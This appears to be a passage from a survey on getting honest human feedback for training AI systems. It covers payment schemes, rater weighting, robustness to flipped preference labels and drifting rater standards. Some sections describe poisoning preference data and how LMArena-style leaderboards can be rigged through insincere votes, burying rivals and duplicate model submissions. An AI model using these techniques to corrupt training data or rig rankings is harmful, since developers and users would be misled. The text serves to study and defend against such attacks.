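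Lehmann also describes more encouraging evidence from a trial in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some learned that they would earn most by predicting what a group of skilled forecasters had said. These participants were more accurate than people on flat pay, and not significantly less accurate than people paid according to the real outcome. They had good reason to think the skilled forecasters were close to the truth. A rater has less reason to think that an anonymous stranger's answer is close to the truth, and none if the question is about her own preferences.

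Many studies of these schemes don't explain the formula to participants and only assure them that honesty will maximise their pay. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it works fairly well. In one experiment, people who had to donate part of their earnings gave away 44%, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. With the assurance added, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. However, the assurance may be false, because honesty maximises a person's pay only if the others are honest too. Raters who discover this may stop believing the company's instructions. It is also hard to tell whether the formulas themselves improve honesty, since the assurance alone may explain the effect. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using the schemes yet.

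### Charging raters for their effect on others

Peer prediction assumes that a rater cares about her payment and not about what the company does with her answer. Lehmann points out that people who care about the final decision need different incentives. One possibility is to charge each person for the loss that her answers cause to others. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule sets

charge = best total value the others could get without her − total value they get from the chosen option.

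In Nina and Omar's earlier choice, with values in dollars, option a is worth $0.50 to each of them, while option b is worth $0.75 to Nina and nothing to Omar. If both are honest, a wins. Omar would have chosen a anyway, so Nina pays nothing and gains $0.50. If she exaggerates and makes b win, she gets $0.75 but pays for Omar's loss of $0.50, which leaves her with $0.25. When Omar is honest, he pays $0.25, because without him Nina would have had b, which is worth $0.25 more to her than a. He is still left with $0.25, compared with nothing if b had won.

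This rule comes much closer than peer prediction to eliciting a rater's own values. Nora could say she prefers brief replies, and she would pay only if her answer changed the outcome. The rule also takes account of how strongly people feel, unlike the medians that resist exaggeration without using payments.

In the standard form of the rule, people must state what every option is worth to them, which few raters could do for chatbot replies. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate these values from comparisons instead. They study households that can help an electricity grid by moving their heating or laundry to another time. A household may find it hard to put a price on doing the laundry at midnight but easy to choose between two schedules. The method fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each household's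 answers and uses the estimated costs to choose the schedules and set the payments.

Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household's gain from misreporting is at most of the order of

d × √(log(1/δ) / K),

where d is the number of features that determine its costs, K is the number of comparisons it makes, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. An honest household could also lose up to this amount by taking part, because the payments depend on imperfect estimates. The method chooses informative pairs and can repeat them, so a household whose costs depend on five features needs to see only 15 different pairs. If the households and the grid operator interact over T rounds, the cumulative loss grows roughly as T^(2/3), so it takes eight times as many rounds to halve the average loss per round.

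The guarantee assumes that each household's cost is a weighted sum of known features and that the planner knows how erratic the household's choices are. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a numerical study of an electricity market, which provides little evidence of how raters of AI systems would react to being charged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists ordinary users among the people who may want to steer a model, and a company can hardly charge them for clicking a thumbs-up button.

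Money is also a doubtful measure of how much people care about a chatbot's behaviour. A wealthy rater might offer $100 to remove jokes she finds mildly annoying, while a poorer rater couldn't offer as much to remove advice that could harm him. The rule would then choose the outcome with the highest value in dollars, even if that outcome did more harm than good.

Groups can also defeat the rule by exaggerating together. Suppose two raters share Nina's tastes and two share Omar's. If everyone is honest, option a wins by $2.00 to $1.50. If both raters in Nina's group instead claim that option b is worth $10 more to them than it is, b wins. It would still win if either of them dropped out, so neither pays anything. Each gains $0.25, and the real total value to the four raters falls from $2.00 to $1.50.

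### Giving accurate raters more weight

Some raters want influence more than money, so a platform can reward them by giving more weight to their answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies this to services that depend on reports from many people, such as traffic apps. A language model produces two statements about a road, one that it is congested and one that it is clear. Drivers report how likely the first statement is to be correct. The platform takes a weighted average of their reports and trains the language model on the result with DPO. It later checks the true state of the road, for example with pavement sensors, and adjusts each driver's weight according to her accuracy.

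A simple rule shows how this can reward honesty. After each round, multiply a driver's weight by

1 − α × (report − truth)²,

where the truth is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it wasn't, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion, and α = 0.5. If she reports 70%, she expects to lose 10.5% of her weight. If she exaggerates and reports 100% to pull the average towards her view, she expects to lose 15%. An exaggerated report has more effect today but leaves her with less influence later.

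Hao and Duan prove that their own weighting method makes honest reports the best choice for drivers who want long-term influence. Over T rounds, its total loss exceeds that of always relying on the most accurate driver by an amount of order √T. The average excess loss per round therefore falls by a factor of ten when T goes from 100 to 10,000. The same rate holds if the platform hears from only one driver per round, and the method tolerates some errors in the later check.

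Taking the median report can do much worse, with a loss proportional to T. Suppose one driver can see the road and four others know nothing about it and always report 50%. The median is 50% in every round, however often the first driver turns out to be right, so the platform never uses her information even though nobody is lying. A common alternative estimates each driver's reliability statistically, treating the true answer as unknown. Hao and Duan show that this method can also fail to identify the most accurate driver when drivers are strategic, and the loss can again grow in proportion to T.

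The drivers in the model want influence in general and have no particular outcome in mind. A rater who wants a particular outcome could give accurate answers for months and then use her extra weight to push one false answer that matters to her, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

The method also works only if the company can later find out the right answer. A road sensor can show whether there was a traffic jam, but no later measurement shows which of two poems is better. If the company treated the majority's verdict as the truth, it would again be rewarding agreement, and raters with unusual tastes would gradually lose influence. It could instead weight raters by accuracy on factual questions and equally on questions of value, but a comparison between two replies often involves both. A rater who prefers the more cautious of two medical answers may overestimate the treatment's risk, or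 she may be less willing to take risks. Accuracy is a reason to give her answer less weight only in the first case.

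## Learning when some of the comparisons are false

Payments and voting rules keep raters honest only if the designer has understood what raters want. Another approach ignores motives and assumes only that at most a certain amount of the data is false. The developer then looks for a learning method guaranteed to do tolerably well whichever answers are false. This treats a bored worker, a rater like Nina and someone trying to wreck the system the same way. But the developer has to set the limit, and the guarantee fails if more of the data is false than the limit allows.

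### What the limit applies to

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker who has seen all the comparisons in a fixed dataset can alter up to a fraction ε of them, by flipping answers or by changing the record of what the raters compared.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, assume that at most C answers are false in total. Their learner picks its questions one at a time, and an adversary who sees both the pair and the true answer decides whether to flip that answer. If C stays at 100, false answers make up at most 1% of 10,000 comparisons but only 0.01% of a million, so more data can outweigh them. More data can't outweigh false answers if their share stays fixed.

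Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, allow every answer to be somewhat wrong but require the errors to shrink. At round t, the rater misjudges the score gap between two options by at most a constant times

t^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1.

If ρ is 0.5 and the constant is 1, she can be off by up to 1 point in the first round, 0.1 points in round 100 and 0.01 points in round 10,000. This shrinking limit describes a well-meaning person who is learning her own tastes.

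### How flipped answers move a score

Suppose A wins 73 of 100 honest comparisons with B, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.99. The table shows the estimated gap after some answers are flipped.

| Answers flipped | Gap if the flips are random | Gap if every flip goes against A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 24 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| 30 | 0.37 | −0.28 |

Random flips shrink the gap between two options' shares of wins, but on average they can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the answers. Engineers who know the flip rate ε can correct for them, because the honest share of wins is (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε). Christiano and colleagues made a correction of this kind when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. No such formula works for targeted flips, because the engineers don't know which option the flips favour.

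Flips do more harm when they are concentrated on one prompt than when they are spread out. Suppose ten unrelated prompts each have two replies and 100 comparisons that split 73 to 27 in favor of the better reply, and an attacker flips 30 of the 1,000 answers, or 3%. If he flips three per prompt, every gap falls to 0.85, and a policy trained with β = 0.1 still gives the better reply more than 99.9% of the time. If he flips all 30 on one prompt, the majority there reverses, the gap becomes −0.28, and the policy gives the worse reply 94% of the time.

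When prompts share features, the choice of pair matters too. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study DPO for policies that score each reply by a weighted sum of features. Flipping one answer changes that comparison's pull on the weights by

β × (features of one reply − features of the other).

Flipping a comparison has almost no effect when the two replies are nearly identical, but the effect becomes large as they differ more. Its size is the same whichever reply won, so engineers can calculate it before training without knowing which comparisons are false.

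### Choosing pairs while an adversary flips answers

Di and colleagues' method, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar things. In each round it fits scores to the earlier answers, then picks a pair with high estimated scores, adding a bonus if the gap between the two is still uncertain. The new answer enters later fits with weight

w = min(1, α / u),

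where u measures how little the earlier comparisons reveal about that gap. With α = 0.1, an answer with u = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2.

A recipe app might have compared hundreds of sweet and savoury dishes but never a spicy one. In an ordinary fit, the first answer about a spicy dish would largely determine the estimate for spiciness, so flipping that one answer would badly distort it. RCDB gives a first answer little influence until more answers agree with it, even if that answer is honest.

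The cumulative loss over T rounds is at most of the order of

(d√T + dC) / κ,

where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible score gaps. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every curve that links scores to choices. Over 10,000 rounds √T is 100, so up to about 100 false answers add no more to the bound than ordinary uncertainty does.

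κ can be very small. If score gaps can be as large as 2, dividing by κ multiplies the bound by about 9.5, and if they can reach 6, by about 405. A refined version of the method for the logistic curve removes this factor from the √T term. It stays in the term for false answers, because the adversary can save his flips for lopsided pairs, where a small change in how often each option wins implies a large change in the gap.

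False answers do even more harm when the learner has to avoid bad outcomes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) judges a policy by its average result in the worst share α of cases (a different α from the one above). If α is 10%, the paper's bound on the ordinary statistical loss is about three times as large as for the plain average, and its bound on the loss from false answers is ten times as large.

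The developer has to give RCDB a value for C, the number of false answers, in advance. If the developer allows for C̄ false answers and there are fewer, the bound on the loss still depends on C̄ rather than the actual number. With 10,000 rounds, allowing for 100 false answers roughly doubles the bound even when every rater is honest, and allowing for 1,000 makes it about eleven times as large. If there are more false answers than the developer allowed for, the guarantee no longer holds and the loss can grow in proportion to T, the number of rounds. Di and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid this tradeoff against an adversary who sees each pair before deciding whether to falsify the answer. An algorithm that is near-optimal with honest raters can't also keep its average loss shrinking once there are more than roughly √T false answers.

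The learner doesn't need to know C if the adversary is weaker and has to commit before seeing which pair the learner picks. For this case, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) uses two copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy picks an option and is told whether that option won. False answers then add only about C to the loss. But the method learns about each option separately, which is impractical for chatbot replies, where the options are practically endless.

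### Cleaning a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset can't ask again about a suspicious answer. Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the scores and the subset of answers that fit each other best. It fits scores to the answers, keeps the 1 − ε share that those scores make most likely, fits again, and repeats until the fit barely improves. They then train a policy on the resulting reward with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

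In the earlier 73-to-27 split, with ε set at 10%, an attacker who flips ten votes from A to B changes the count to 63 to 37 and lowers the estimated gap from 0.99 to 0.53. Trimming then removes ten votes for B, which leaves 63 to 27 and raises the estimate to 0.85.

If everyone was honest, trimming still removes ten votes for B, so the count becomes 73 to 17 and the gap rises to 1.46. If the attacker exaggerated A's lead by flipping ten votes from B to A, the count is 83 to 17 and the gap is 1.59. Trimming then raises the gap to 2.47. Trimming discards unlikely answers as suspicious, so on a single pair it always strengthens the majority.

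Trimming doesn't help with the ten unrelated prompts either. The false answers look normal because they are the majority on the attacked prompt. The program instead deletes the least likely answers, which are the honest minority votes on the other nine prompts. The attack can be exposed only if the prompts share features, so that honest answers to the other prompts show what the answer to the attacked one should have been.

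This is why Mandal and colleagues' bounds depend on how well the comparisons cover the features. If the comparisons vary enough in every direction, the bound on the policy's shortfall grows almost in proportion to ε. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the problem to several learning agents, notes that proportional growth is the best possible in closely related problems. If the comparisons mainly cover what a good policy would do, the bound grows as √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on how one measures coverage. To halve it, a developer would then have to cut the share of false comparisons to a quarter or a sixteenth of its value.

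These bounds show how the loss grows, but they are poor estimates of its size. For a task with H steps and d features, the √ε bound also contains the factor H²d^(3/2), which is above 3,000 when H and d are both ten. Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in preliminary simulations on a grid and left its effect on language models for later work.

Yang and colleagues choose which pairs to remove without looking at the rater's answers, so they avoid penalising unusual ones. To guard against up to K flips, their method removes the K pairs whose replies differ most, since a flip there could do the most damage. When all N answers are honest, this changes the average training signal by at most 4βK/N. An attacker can still flip K of the remaining pairs, but each flip has a smaller effect. Very different replies are often the most informative ones to compare, so a softer version keeps these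 pairs and gives them less weight. In tests on three public preference datasets, outright removal helped most when the flips were concentrated where they could do the most damage.

### Raters whose errors shrink with experience

A person who has never tried a kind of film can give a wrong answer about it without meaning to mislead. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) model someone who discovers her tastes by using a recommender system. In each round, the system offers her two items. She picks one based on her current estimate of her tastes, finds out how much she enjoys it and updates the estimate. The system sees only her choice.

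Her estimates are accurate only for things like those she has already tried. After n similar items, her error at round t is at most roughly

c × t^γ / √n,

where c is a constant and γ describes how slowly she learns. With c = 1 and γ close to 0, 100 horror films bring her error about horror down to 0.1 but teach her nothing about documentaries. She may also be drawn to the unfamiliar or put off by it, and this can change from one round to the next.

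Asking the rater the same question many times doesn't average these errors away. If she wrongly expects to dislike documentaries, she turns them down, so she never finds out that she would enjoy them and keeps turning them down. The recommender learns from her refusals and may stop offering documentaries.

Yao and colleagues' method keeps a region of tastes that she could plausibly have and uses her answers to cut parts of it away. Because an inexperienced answer could cut away her real tastes, the method also has to work out when an answer is reliable enough to use. The cumulative loss is at most of the order of

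d² × T^(1/2 + γ).

Ignoring the other factors, this is 100 over 10,000 rounds for a fast learner with γ near 0, and 1,000 for a slower one with γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.5 her errors may never shrink, and the system can't be sure of learning anything from her. The experiments used only synthetic data.

One might expect honest, shrinking errors to be much easier to handle than sabotage. Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case they cost at least on the order of

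d × max(√T, T^ρ),

which is the same order as earlier results for arbitrary false answers with the same total size. The rater's errors get smaller, but so do the differences that the learner still needs to detect. Late in training it is comparing options that are almost equally good, and a tiny error is enough to hide which is better. Cheng and colleagues say only that their result "hints" that the two problems are equally hard, because the earlier results concern somewhat different settings. It also shows that Yao and colleagues' bound grows with T no faster than it has to.

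Cheng and colleagues' method reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, by adjusting its choices in smaller steps when larger errors are expected. For ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds, the steps are a tenth as large as for ρ = 0.5. If the rater makes no errors beyond ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, these smaller steps increase the loss on some problems from order √T to order T^0.75, or from 100 to 1,000.

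### Manipulated votes on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards for language models use comparisons from strangers, some of whom may have a stake in the result. On LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by score. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public set of more than 100,000 of these votes on 55 models to calculate how far someone could raise a chosen model by adding data.

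They added at most 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total. Insincere votes raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could gain more than ten. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. Some of the insincere votes were on pairs that didn't include the favoured model, since lowering its rivals also improves its rank. This tactic, burying, works against any Borda count.

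Two other kinds of manipulation don't need false votes. Someone can submit extra copies of a model that loses to the favoured model but beats its rivals, which raised models by up to 15 places, though usually by between one and seven. Someone can also ask mostly about topics, or in languages, where the favoured model does well, and then vote honestly, which also raised models by up to 15 places. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places. A limit on false answers doesn't protect against either method, because they change which comparisons are made, and the answers can all be true.

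Counting places exaggerates the change in scores, because a model just below a group with similar scores can pass many of them with a small gain. Even without manipulation, including or leaving out one developer's models moved some of the others by up to four places, and chance explained only part of that movement. A lead of two or three places is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

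Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to manipulate a live leaderboard, and their main results assume that a manipulator can tell which models are answering. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. When the researchers varied the size of the dataset from a quarter to twice the original, the number of votes needed rose roughly in proportion. If that holds for larger datasets, a manipulator would need 100,000 votes (2% of 5 million), which would be far harder to add unnoticed.

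They tested one defence, which gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models, so that results near the bottom matter less. The best setting cut the largest gain from submitting extra models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Stronger weighting did worse than this setting, with a largest gain of 12 places and an average of 4.39. They also suggest, but didn't test, verified accounts, limits on submitting many similar models, checks for people whose votes always help the same model, and equal weight for each group of similar prompts.

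### Unpopular answers and false ones

The defences can also affect honest people. Someone who uses a chatbot only in her own language may always vote for the model that handles that language best, and her votes would look like a campaign for that model.

Trimming has the same problem. In the Pell Grant example, a developer who sets ε at 20% to be safe would delete every vote for mentioning the grant, since those votes make up 20% of the total. The data would look identical if everyone opposed mentioning the grant and an attacker had flipped 20% of the answers.

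The limit on false answers therefore has to come from outside the comparisons. A company that verifies accounts and allows each person 50 answers knows that 20 colluding raters can contribute at most 1,000, or 1% of a dataset of 100,000, but it still has to assume that there are no more than 20. For questions of fact, it can recheck a random sample. If 300 rechecked answers are all correct, the false share is probably below 1%. But 1,000 false answers are still enough to control the majority on many individual prompts, and rechecking can't show that an answer to a question of taste was false.

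All these methods also assume that most of the data is sound. In the earlier phone example, 69% of customers preferred the assistant's false claim. Trimming 10% of the answers would remove only ones that favored the honest reply.

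## Raters who change as the system learns

A rater can give two contradictory answers in good faith. Suppose Priya is helping to train a cooking assistant. In January she gives its lentil soup a thumbs-up, and in June she gives the same recipe a thumbs-down. Her standard may have risen because the assistant's other recipes have improved. She may have learned something about her own tastes after five months of cooking with coriander. Or she may still like the soup and be marking it down to teach the assistant to use less salt.

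A developer should treat these cases differently. If Priya's standard moved, both answers are accurate comparisons of the soup with the assistant's usual cooking at the time. If she learned about her tastes, the June answer is the better guide to them. If she was teaching, she used the thumbs-down to tell the assistant something about salt, so it is weak evidence about the soup itself.

People's values also change for reasons unrelated to the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in circumstances as causes, and criticises alignment methods that treat one set of values as fixed. Systems that gain by changing their raters' values are a separate problem.

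### A standard that moves with the system

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green, alright dogs took a long way round, and good dogs took the shortest clean route. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats), where zero meant doing nothing.

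The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. It behaved as described in the first two rounds, and every dog took the alright route in the third. The first step of the third round was therefore the same for everyone, and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Change in the third round | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | 9.8 | 24 |
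| Alright | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to criticise. The alright dog scored lowest, though not significantly lower than the good dog. If people had simply scored the change in behaviour, the good dog would have scored lowest and the alright dog about zero. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, but not that it follows an exact formula. Some participants may have been punishing a lack of progress.

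### Treating feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the following model of such feedback:

feedback = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here V^π(s) is what the current policy π earns on average from situation s onwards, and Q^π(s, a) is what it earns on average if it takes action a first. The difference, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is the action's advantage. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the gain over the average action taken in that situation. It can be positive, unlike the optimal advantage in Knox and colleagues' work, which compares each action with the best one.

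Suppose an action is worth 5 and a robot's current behaviour is worth 3. A rater who scores the action relative to that behaviour gives it +2. If the robot starts taking the action half the time, its behaviour is worth 4 and she gives the action +1. Once the robot always takes it, the behaviour is worth 5 and she gives the action 0, even though she thinks as highly of it as she did at the start.

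A learner that treats this feedback as reward will misread it. After one +2 and nine zeros, the best action's average score is 0.2. Suppose the robot also tried an action worth 4 at the beginning, when its behaviour was worth 3, and earned +1. That action still averages +1, so the robot switches to it from the better one. Another problem, which earlier researchers observed, is that a learner that adds up feedback over time may find a loop that earns praise on every lap.

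MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters = α × feedback × ∇ ln π(a | s).

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Zero feedback changes nothing, so the robot keeps its best action when the praise stops. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. The proof also holds if the rater measures actions against some other standard, as long as she applies the same one to every action in a given situation.

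In a test on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. MacGlashan and colleagues compared it with TAMER, an older algorithm that learns a score for each action from feedback and takes the action with the highest score. TAMER learned the three simplest behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also unlearned correct behaviour. After many quick rewards for staying near the ball, the robot correctly stayed when both objects were present, but it drove off when the trainer gave it one more reward. TAMER had treated that single reward, which was smaller than the earlier bursts, as evidence that staying was worth less than before.

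This is thin evidence that COACH would work with ordinary users, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who used the strategies COACH supports. One of TAMER's two failures was also unrelated to changing standards. It happened because the trainer needed to reward a long run of past actions, which TAMER doesn't allow. COACH also needs fresh feedback, because a stored +2 will keep pushing the policy towards an action long after the rater would have stopped praising it.

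Comparisons avoid part of this problem because a rater comparing two replies to the same prompt applies the same standard to both, so it cancels out. Suppose reply A is worth 5 and reply B is worth 3. She scores them +2 and 0 if her standard is 3, and 0 and −2 if it is 5. The gap is 2 either way, so under the Bradley–Terry model she picks A 88% of the time. The dog experiment is therefore more relevant to thumbs-up buttons than to pairwise comparisons.

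The cancellation fails when a rater's judgment of each clip includes what she expects the system to earn afterwards, as Assmus and colleagues assume. Suppose clip A earns 2 points and ends with the task unfinished, while clip B earns 4 and completes it. If the rater expects the system to earn only 1 more point after A, B is ahead by 1 and she picks A 27% of the time. Once the system has learned to earn 6 points after A instead of 1, A is ahead by 4 and she picks it 98% of the time. Her old answer was right when she gave it, but continuing to use it introduces error into the reward model.

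### Inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning

Priya's discovery about coriander is a different kind of change, because her early answers were mistakes by her own later standards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The observer sees what the person chose but not how rewarding each choice was, which the person does see. Unlike Yao and colleagues' recommender, which could decide which items to offer a learning user, this observer has no control over the options.

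The weaker of the paper's two assumptions is that the person's cumulative loss grows more slowly than the number of choices, so her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what is best for her by assuming that her last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this guess has a cumulative loss at most 1 greater than hers. If she loses 100 points over 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101. When she faces several kinds of situation, the observer copies her last choice in each kind, and the extra loss is at most the number of kinds.

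In general, low cumulative loss reveals only a rater's best action in each situation. The proof uses a rater who always makes the same choice. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She might love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or she might enjoy all films equally. Her choices are the same and her loss is zero in both cases, so any estimate of her rewards must be well off in at least one of them, however long the observer watches. The difference matters when the cinema stops showing thrillers, because she would get nothing from a comedy in the first case but enjoy it in the second.

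A stronger assumption gives the observer more to work with. Suppose she chooses each option with probability proportional to

e^(β × her current estimate of its reward),

and her estimates approach the truth fast enough that their total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap multiplied by β. She now picks lesser options some of the time, and how often she does so shows how close they are to the best. The observer counts all her choices from the start and calculates

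estimated reward of a = (1/β) × [ln(share of a) − average of ln(share) over all options] + a constant.

Early mistakes matter less in this calculation as she makes more choices. Suppose β is 1 and the true gap between A and B is 0.99, but she can't tell them apart for her first 100 choices and picks A half the time. After that she picks A 73% of the time. The estimated gap is 0.88 after 1,000 choices and 0.98 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in her estimates grows no faster than √T over T choices, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T. The result applies to the rewards of all the options, not just the reward of the best one.

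The bound gets worse when the rater rarely picks some option, because it divides by the share of the option she picks least. A share of 1% multiplies the bound by 100. The observer also has to know β, which can't be inferred from choices alone. The rater's estimates must converge, so the result doesn't cover someone whose tastes keep drifting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unrealistic about human limits, since a person would have to estimate every reward perfectly to follow it exactly.

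### Change and noise in real answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions to study how real people's answers change. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

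People changed their answers to repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Most people were either stable on both measures (147) or unstable on both (153). Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For the unstable group, a network trained on a single session also made more errors the further ahead it predicted. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other.

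The people whose answers were most stable relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. A system should learn from their early answers if they were getting tired, but from their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and two weeks is a short time for moral views to change. They also weren't training a system that improved as they answered, so the study can't show how much more their answers would change if their standards shifted as the system improved.

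### Raters who teach

The strategic raters in earlier sections misreported to gain something for themselves, often at someone else's expense. A teacher also chooses her answers for their effect on the learner, but she wants the learner to end up with an accurate idea of her values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game mentioned earlier, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper proves that a person who acts as if she were alone may not play the game as well as possible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger versions of the game. In these solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching,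 and she gets a higher reward.

A real robot may not know whether someone is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two ways of guessing wrong. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and thinks there is a 50% chance that it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who takes any good route, walks on it half the time, while a teacher always walks on it to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. Its estimate of the chance that grass is allowed falls to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is a teacher, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

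The table gives the average squared difference between the robot's estimate and the true value, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

| | Person is literal | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she is literal | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 0.25 | 0 |

Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is the worst case. Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot share a goal, this mistake never leads to a better result than mistaking a teacher for a literal person. A robot that assumes a literal person responds as well as possible to a literal person, so a robot that assumes a teacher can't do better with the same person. And if the robot takes people literally, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because her teaching is designed to help that robot.

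Milli and Dragan tested this on routes that 60 people had drawn for an earlier study. Each person crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the person 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others also earned the points a learner would score after watching them, and they tended to visit more of the safe colours and to loop back over safe tiles.

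As the proof predicts, robots that assumed teaching did worse with literal people than robots that assumed literal behaviour did with teachers. But even when people were trying to teach, assuming teaching was slightly less accurate than taking them literally, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation of that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, which was still better than taking people literally. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

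A more accurate model of the rater may not fix this. Suppose that, of nine raters, three value brevity and six value detail. Two of the brevity group pick a short reply and one picks a medium one, while two of the detail group pick a medium reply and four pick a long one. Two of the three raters who pick a medium reply therefore value detail, so the correct odds are two to one. A model that has the right frequencies for each group but initially treats the groups as equally large gives even odds instead. If the model also wrongly has two thirds of the detail group picking medium replies, it gives the correct odds, because the two errors cancel. Milli and Dragan use an example with this structure to prove that a model can predict behaviour better yet infer values less accurately.

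A developer who doesn't know whether raters are teaching therefore has some reason to take their answers literally. However, the proof assumes that the teaching helps a literal learner, and a rater who exaggerates to make a point can distort a Bradley–Terry fit.

### Remedies and how far they have been tested

A developer can record when each answer was given and let old answers count for less. Stanford's textbook suggests discounting old data, using only a recent window, or looking for points where preferences changed, but it doesn't test these methods on changing raters. The rater in the earlier example picked A 73 times in her first hundred comparisons and 50 times in her next hundred, and pooling all her answers gave a gap of 0.47. If each answer counts 1% less than the one after it, the gap is about 0.25, which is closer to her current indifference. But discounting limits precision.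 With that discount, the estimate can never be more precise than one from about 200 equally weighted answers, so the standard error never falls much below 0.15. Discounting also makes the estimate worse if the later answers come from tired raters. For a moving standard, the developer should record which version of the system the rater had been using as well as the date.

Repeating old questions can show whether a rater has changed or is just inconsistent, provided some repeats come close together and others far apart. If a rater picks option A 90% of the time in March, two of her answers from that month will disagree 18% of the time. If she is only inconsistent, a March answer and a June answer will also disagree 18% of the time. If she has changed and picks A only 10% of the time in June, they will disagree 82% of the time. Keswani and colleagues have shown that repeated questions work as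 a measurement, and that instability is associated with worse predictions. They did not test whether acting on the measurement improves a system.

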